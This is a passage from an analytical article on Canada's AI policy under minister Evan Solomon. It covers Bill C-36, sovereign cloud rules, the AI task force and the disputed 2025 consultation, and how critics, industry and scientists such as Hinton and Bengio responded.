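Solomon tabled Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, on 15 June 2026. The Government of Canada (2026) described it as a cornerstone of the AI strategy. Gowling WLG's *Bill C-36 timeline of developments* (2026) records it as the third attempt to replace the old law, after Bill C-11 in 2020 and Bill C-27 in 2022.

The bill's penalties go up to $10 million or three percent of global revenue, whichever is greater, and up to $25 million or five percent for certain offences, according to the law firm Gowling WLG (2026). A company with $1 billion in global revenue could face a maximum of $30 million, or $50 million for those offences. The bill also has provisions on automated decision-making, so a bank that uses AI to screen loan applicants may have to follow new rules.

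The bill's weak part is enforcement. It would move oversight of private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner, who reports to Parliament, to a new five-member commission that would also police online harms. Geist (2026) called this the bill's "biggest mistake". He expects the modernized law to arrive in 2030 or later because the new regulator will take years to set up. If he is right, the protections Solomon promised at ALL IN will take effect at least four years after the speech.

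Bill C-36 is not yet law. It had had no second-reading debate by late July, according to Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026). MPs were only beginning to study it on 1 December, according to Morin's *Le projet de loi C-36 à l'étude* (2026), a report for the Québec radio station CFNJ. The Bloc Québécois supports the bill in principle but objects that the privacy commissioner would answer only to the government. Critics had made a similar complaint about the commissioner under AIDA.

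Part of the promise to protect children now falls to the culture minister, Marc Miller, who is responsible for Bill C-34, an online safety bill that includes a social media ban for under-16s. The bill was in committee hearings at the start of December, and Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, told MPs that the bill left many issues to later regulations.

### Quantum and the sovereign cloud

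Solomon had also promised a "major quantum initiative" for October 2025, to keep talent and intellectual property in Canada. The government launched it in December instead, as the Canadian Quantum Champions Program, with up to $92 million for Anyon Systems, Nord Quantique, Photonic and Xanadu, or up to $23 million each. The program was more concrete than the "process" he had mentioned in Toronto, and aimed at the same problem of American money drawing the companies to the United States.

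Work on the sovereign cloud is further behind. Solomon told the Montréal audience that Canada needed "a meaningful Canadian sovereign backbone", and AI for All includes a commitment to expand sovereign cloud infrastructure. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no finished national service that a department or hospital could move its data to.

The November 2026 rules of the AI Compute Access Fund now define a sovereign provider as a company incorporated in Canada, with "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority", that keeps its computers and its customers' data in the country. These conditions would reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and make it harder for one of them to switch a service off. But a provider could meet every condition and still have a large American business, which would leave its customers' data exposed to the CLOUD Act.

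An ISED spokesperson told McIntyre that the definition applied only to the fund's subsidy, although the principle was consistent across government. The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, welcomed the definition's clarity and wants Ottawa to use similar criteria for federal contracts in general.

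## How did the press, industry and critics respond, and how did he answer?

The technology press treated the ALL IN keynote mainly as news for startups. BetaKit opened with the early strategy and covered capital, customers and compute before the CLOUD Act. Hemmadi, writing for the business and technology site The Logic, opened with the strategy and the task force, then reported the promised help with raising money. Global News also began with the strategy but gave much more space to digital sovereignty. It was the only one of the three to quote Solomon's warning that people who fear deepfakes and scams won't embrace AI.

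*All in AI*, published in Global Relay's compliance publication GRIP, describes Solomon's speech as a programme of lawmaking. It calls digital sovereignty a "legislative mission" and says capital, customers and compute need "immediate legislative attention". Those phrases are the writer's, and the only direct quotation from Solomon, that "adoption moves at the speed of trust", is not about legislation. Solomon did promise a new privacy law, but the government can buy Canadian software without an AI law. A compliance officer who read only GRIP would have expected far more regulation than Geist later found in AI for All.

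Some of this spread may come from how Solomon talks. Six weeks before ALL IN, the podcast Canadaland's *Evan Almighty* (2025) mocked his "jargon-filled tech-speak" and asked whether he was a chatbot and what the plan was. The chatbot joke was fair, because his regulatory policy was "light, tight, right", a phrase listeners can interpret however they want. The charge that he had no plan was weaker after ALL IN, where he gave a deadline and promised a privacy law.

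BetaKit is the main source for much of what Solomon said in June, but it was not a neutral observer because it was Toronto Tech Week's media partner. *How Toronto Tech Week plans to host 10,000 people this June* (BetaKit, 2025) names Satish Kanwar as a founding partner of the event, and BetaKit's *About us* page lists him as board chair, though he may not have held that post in June 2025. These ties call for some care with the June coverage, but the site has still published criticism. When Joly closed ALL IN by promising to make Cohere a Canadian champion, BetaKit (2025) remarked that governments are "generally bad at picking winners".

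### Audiences and polls

The lunch guests in June applauded Solomon's promise to back winners. The government counted over 6,000 people at ALL IN. Baritugo (2025) put the figure above 6,500 in *ALL IN Conference 2025*, and Lunau put it at nearly 6,500 in *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?* These people came for a two-day conference, so attendance is weak evidence of the minister's own appeal.

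The write-ups were mixed. Lunau, a journalist writing for The Walrus magazine, described a "frothy" mood with an undercurrent of urgency. Baritugo, who runs marketing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, concluded that trust and safety were no longer optional. The Tribune, a student newspaper at McGill University, reported that Solomon "preached" about turning ideas into businesses. His example was an Alberta professor who had raised $7 million to use AI in water treatment, and its reviewer asked whether that was enough to compete with the American industry.

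None of this measures public opinion, because people who attend an AI conference mostly work in AI or want to. Polls are better evidence, and they show much less support for his approach. A Canadian Press story, meadowlakeNOW's *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026), cites an August 2025 Leger poll in which 85 percent wanted governments to regulate AI tools for ethical and safe use. Such a high number is unsurprising, since hardly anyone opposes safety when they don't have to give anything up for it. A November poll of 1,687 people by North Poll Strategies is more informative because it made them choose. Sixty percent preferred a government that was sceptical of AI and tried to prevent harm, and 40 percent preferred a supportive one that made sure the economy benefited.

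The same poll asked what Solomon should prioritize. Sixty percent gave top or very high priority to legislation on safe and ethical use, against 24 percent for removing regulation so that Canadian firms could compete with American ones. (It was an online poll, so it has no margin of error.)

### Industry's welcome

Bergen had responded to the June speech with a warning about ownership. He was warmer about the task force, which he told BetaKit was "exactly the kind of collaborative process that CCI has long called for". He led CCI, a lobby group, and was a member of the task force, so his praise is weak evidence that the process was a good one. Digital Journal's *Canada launches AI Task Force with 30-day sprint for national strategy* reported his membership alongside his statement, and presented the deadline as a sign that Canada could move faster than "the pace of bureaucracy".

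Ian Rae, who runs the cloud company Aptum, was on the task force's infrastructure group while Solomon was promising to support leading companies. Rae disagreed with the minister and argued that the government should value competition instead of picking winners, according to a November post by BetaKit (2025).

Support from people without a seat on the task force is more telling. In a Canadian Press story on radio station CKOM's site, dated 7 October 2025, University of Waterloo economist Joel Blit said he liked the urgency, though a 30-day timeline was "almost unheard of". Canada had ranked 20th among OECD countries on AI adoption in 2023, and Blit thought it was falling behind. Luc Vinet, who heads the AI research consortium IVADO, was "quite positive overall". But Blit also noticed how many members came from industry, and asked who would speak up for education and for the Canadians who might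 not benefit.

### The tilt towards industry

Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, made that objection in more detail in *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy*. She found few specialists in ethics or social science on the original list of 26, and no experts on labour or the environment. Only three members had the job of advising on safe AI and public trust, and one of them, Joelle Pineau, is an executive at Cohere.

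The final list of 28 members supports her. Half were either from companies or investment firms (twelve) or leaders of pro-business advocacy groups (two). There was one trade unionist and nobody from a civil liberties organisation. A coalition from the cultural sector, whose members have an interest in how AI companies use their work, told MPs it was disappointed to have no seat.

Scassa also objected to having members consult their own networks, which she thought sounded like "insider networking". People tend to know people like themselves, so a skewed list of members would also skew the advice. She added that conversations between private citizens were unlikely to leave records that anyone could request under access-to-information law. She called the sprint "a mad rush to a largely predetermined conclusion", since in her view the government already had a strategy and wanted recommendations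 to bolster it.

Solomon had expected complaints. When he named the members, he called the group balanced in "all sorts of ways" and said the goal was "to be effective and to be open". His spokesperson later told the Canadian Press that it was a diverse group from across the country and different sectors. The spokesperson was answering a complaint about geography that Scassa hadn't made, and didn't address the lack of labour and environmental experts.

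One protest did change the task force's membership. A large group of Black academics wrote to Solomon and the party leaders to point out that it had no Black member, although biased AI systems are a particular risk for Black Canadians. The government then "hurriedly" added a Black law student, according to *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa's 2026 review of the process.

### The open letter and the People's Consultation

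The broadest protest came on 31 October, the last day of the public consultation, which is the date on Amnistie internationale's *Lettre ouverte au ministre de l’Intelligence artificielle et de l’Innovation numérique* (2025), the French version of an open letter to Solomon, Joly and the task force. It had more than 160 signatories, made up of over 40 organisations and over 120 individuals, according to the Privacy and Access Council of Canada (2025). They included both Canadian sections of Amnesty International, YWCA Canada and Andrew Clement, who had counted the groups consulted on Bill C-27. The English text, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, has three demands:

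- extend the consultation deadline to 2 February 2026
- reconstitute the task force so that it represents people more equitably and can deal with AI's threats to them
- rewrite the survey, which the signatories considered biased towards business and economic interests

Much of the letter lists harms, including biased hiring systems, sexual deepfakes of classmates, data centres' use of water and energy, and the suicides of teenagers after long conversations with chatbots. The signatories argued that nobody could give useful written advice on all this in 30 days at short notice. Many had already taken part in a consultation on AIDA that they considered flawed. They had "had enough" and refused to take part in the new one.

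The signatories also quoted Solomon's "over-indexing" phrase, but applied it to "harm prevention". Hemmadi reported that in June Solomon had applied it to "warnings and regulation". The difference matters because a minister can want fewer rules and still want to prevent harm, and Solomon had promised legal protections against deepfakes. He had offered much less on hiring systems or data centres' water use, so the signatories had reason to worry even if the paraphrase was unfair.

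Ron Deibert, who signed the letter, directs the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group known for exposing digital surveillance. "I don't want to lend credibility to such flawed processes by participating," he told The Walrus, according to Citizen Lab (2026). He wanted much more transparency from AI companies and updated privacy laws. Solomon had already promised to update the privacy laws, so they disagreed partly about whether to trust the process. But refusing to take part left the official record without some of the people who knew the most about AI's harms.

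The signatories set up a rival process, the People's Consultation on AI, which took submissions from 21 January to 15 March 2026. It accepted anything from notes of a neighbourhood discussion to expert analysis, according to the Canadian Civil Liberties Association. Mark Hancock, national president of the Canadian Union of Public Employees, called for strong laws in a statement for the launch, even though his union had a member on the official task force. The People's Consultation gave critics more time and a freer format, but its participants also chose themselves, so it can't show what Canadians in general think.

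The government did not extend the deadline, and the survey closed before the government could have rewritten it. In hindsight, an extension would have caused little difficulty. The government published its summary of the responses in February 2026 and the strategy in June, so a 2 February deadline would still have left four months before the strategy came out.

### What the government did with 11,000 responses

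The turnout is the government's best reply to the charge that the consultation was a sham. ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports over 11,300 participants and 64,600 answers to 26 questions, the largest consultation in the department's history. Peter Wall, Solomon's director of communications, told the Canadian Press in January that the process was "broad and multi-channel" and included the survey, roundtables, and continuing talks with civil society and labour.

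The large response was not necessarily representative. Only 7.6 percent of those who gave a location were in Québec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population. Among the 1,860 people who named their sector, 35 percent worked in technology. The choice of questions also mattered, since only three of the 26 were about safety and public trust.

Solomon had said in November that AI would process some of the responses. ISED used a Canadian survey tool and four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find and sort common themes. Human reviewers then checked and refined the results. CCLA's complaint that AI was assessing the submissions "rather than public officials" is therefore overstated, though it's unclear how many submissions a person read in full. Alex Kohut, founder of North Poll Strategies, suspected that some respondents had used AI to fill in the long form.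 He described the possible outcome as "a robot telling a robot what to do for the policy".

The summary of the consultation is a bigger problem than ISED's use of AI to sort 64,600 answers, which was reasonable and openly disclosed. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* pointed out that the summary makes sweeping statements about what respondents "strongly emphasized" without giving figures for how many held each view. ISED also aimed to sort responses with at least 90 percent accuracy but didn't disclose its prompts or how it judged success. At 90 percent, roughly 6,500 answers could be in the wrong category.

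BetaKit did its own count in *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* and found language about economic benefits in 35.6 percent of entries and language about harms in 34.6 percent. Productivity, which is central to Solomon's case for adoption, appeared in 21 percent, and environmental harms in 27 percent. The method is rough, since an answer that dismisses ethical worries still contains the word "ethical". Even so, harms appear to have been about as prominent as growth, which the official summary did not show. The minister's office pointed BetaKit to the published data and did not explain how it had weighted the responses.

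Scassa gave the government credit for publishing that data and the task force's reports, because it let outsiders check the work. Geist ran the reports through two language models and argued that ISED had softened them to suggest a consensus that didn't exist. Scassa similarly found that respondents had asked for "meaningful regulation", strict liability and penalties, but ISED's conclusions emphasized certification, audits and AI literacy. She called this "a rather convenient consensus" around where the government was probably heading anyway.

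### The Logic Summit and SAAS NORTH

On 3 November, three days after the open letter, Solomon appeared at The Logic Summit in Toronto. Reevely (2025) reported in *AI adoption is just as important as AI sovereignty, Solomon says* that Solomon still didn't want Canada to be a farm team, but considered it more important that Canadian people and businesses start using AI. The headline and The Logic's summary of the day, however, present adoption and sovereignty as equally important. Without a direct quotation, it's hard to know how firmly he ranked them.

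If he did put adoption first, he made a different choice from the one Bergen had urged in June. The government has since moved partway back towards ownership, with the higher compute subsidy for Canadian-owned providers.

Solomon also sounded more worried about AI than he had in the summer. "There are genuine concerns about AI running out of control," he said. He named job losses as a second worry, and said the government had to respond with "workforce and skills". Training may help an office worker whose job is disappearing, but it doesn't help developers control an AI system. He may have meant training only as a response to job losses, in which case he offered no remedy for loss of control.

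Solomon was more combative later that month at SAAS NORTH, a conference for software companies. BetaKit reported that he advised entrepreneurs not to take critics too seriously, telling them, "The dogs bark and the caravan moves on." He was talking about their critics, not necessarily his own, but the proverb was awkward coming from a minister whom 160 signatories had just accused of not listening.

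Most of the talk promoted the autumn budget, which had set aside about $925 million over five years for public AI computing infrastructure. In BetaKit's *Canada’s AI ambitions with Minister Evan Solomon* (2025), he presented the commitments as the result of a listening tour. He also said entrepreneurs everywhere now had tools once concentrated in Silicon Valley, and that the remaining need was capital.

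### Hinton, Bengio and severe risks

Two of the scientists whose work Solomon's government celebrates spoke at the same events, and they were much more worried than he was. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his foundational work on AI, told a Toronto Tech Week audience that AI could threaten humanity's existence. According to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*, his two main concerns were that bad actors could misuse AI and that superintelligent systems could act outside human control. He compared technology companies that resist regulation to oil companies that oppose environmental rules.

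Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere and a former protégé of Hinton's, shared the stage. He agreed that safety was important but disagreed about the extent and nature of the risks. Hinton did praise the government's compute strategy.

Yoshua Bengio, the Montréal computer scientist who also warns that AI could wipe out humanity, made a more commercial argument for safety at ALL IN. In Baritugo's account, he said companies want "some sufficient level of confidence that the AI is going to behave well" before they deploy it. By that argument, safety is part of a system's capability. This is close to Solomon's claim that adoption depends on trust, although Solomon was mostly talking about how the public feels rather than how the system behaves. A company can win people's trust with a good privacy policy and still sell a model that behaves dangerously.

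In press reports of his June and September speeches, Solomon discusses deepfakes, scams, children's data and jobs, but not catastrophic misuse or loss of control. His November remark came closest to addressing those two risks. His government was doing a little more about safety than he said on stage. It had a safety institute, Bengio led a safety group attached to its advisory council, and Sam Ramadori of LawZero, Bengio's safety organisation, sat on the task force. None of them had the legal power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

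Before the strategy came out in 2026, Solomon dealt with more serious cases mainly by talking to the companies. He pressed OpenAI for more transparency and stronger safety measures after it emerged that the company had flagged the ChatGPT account of the mass shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. He also met Anthropic about Claude Mythos, a model that the company said could expose vulnerabilities in secure systems. He called Anthropic's decision to limit the release, which no Canadian AI law would have required, a "responsible path".
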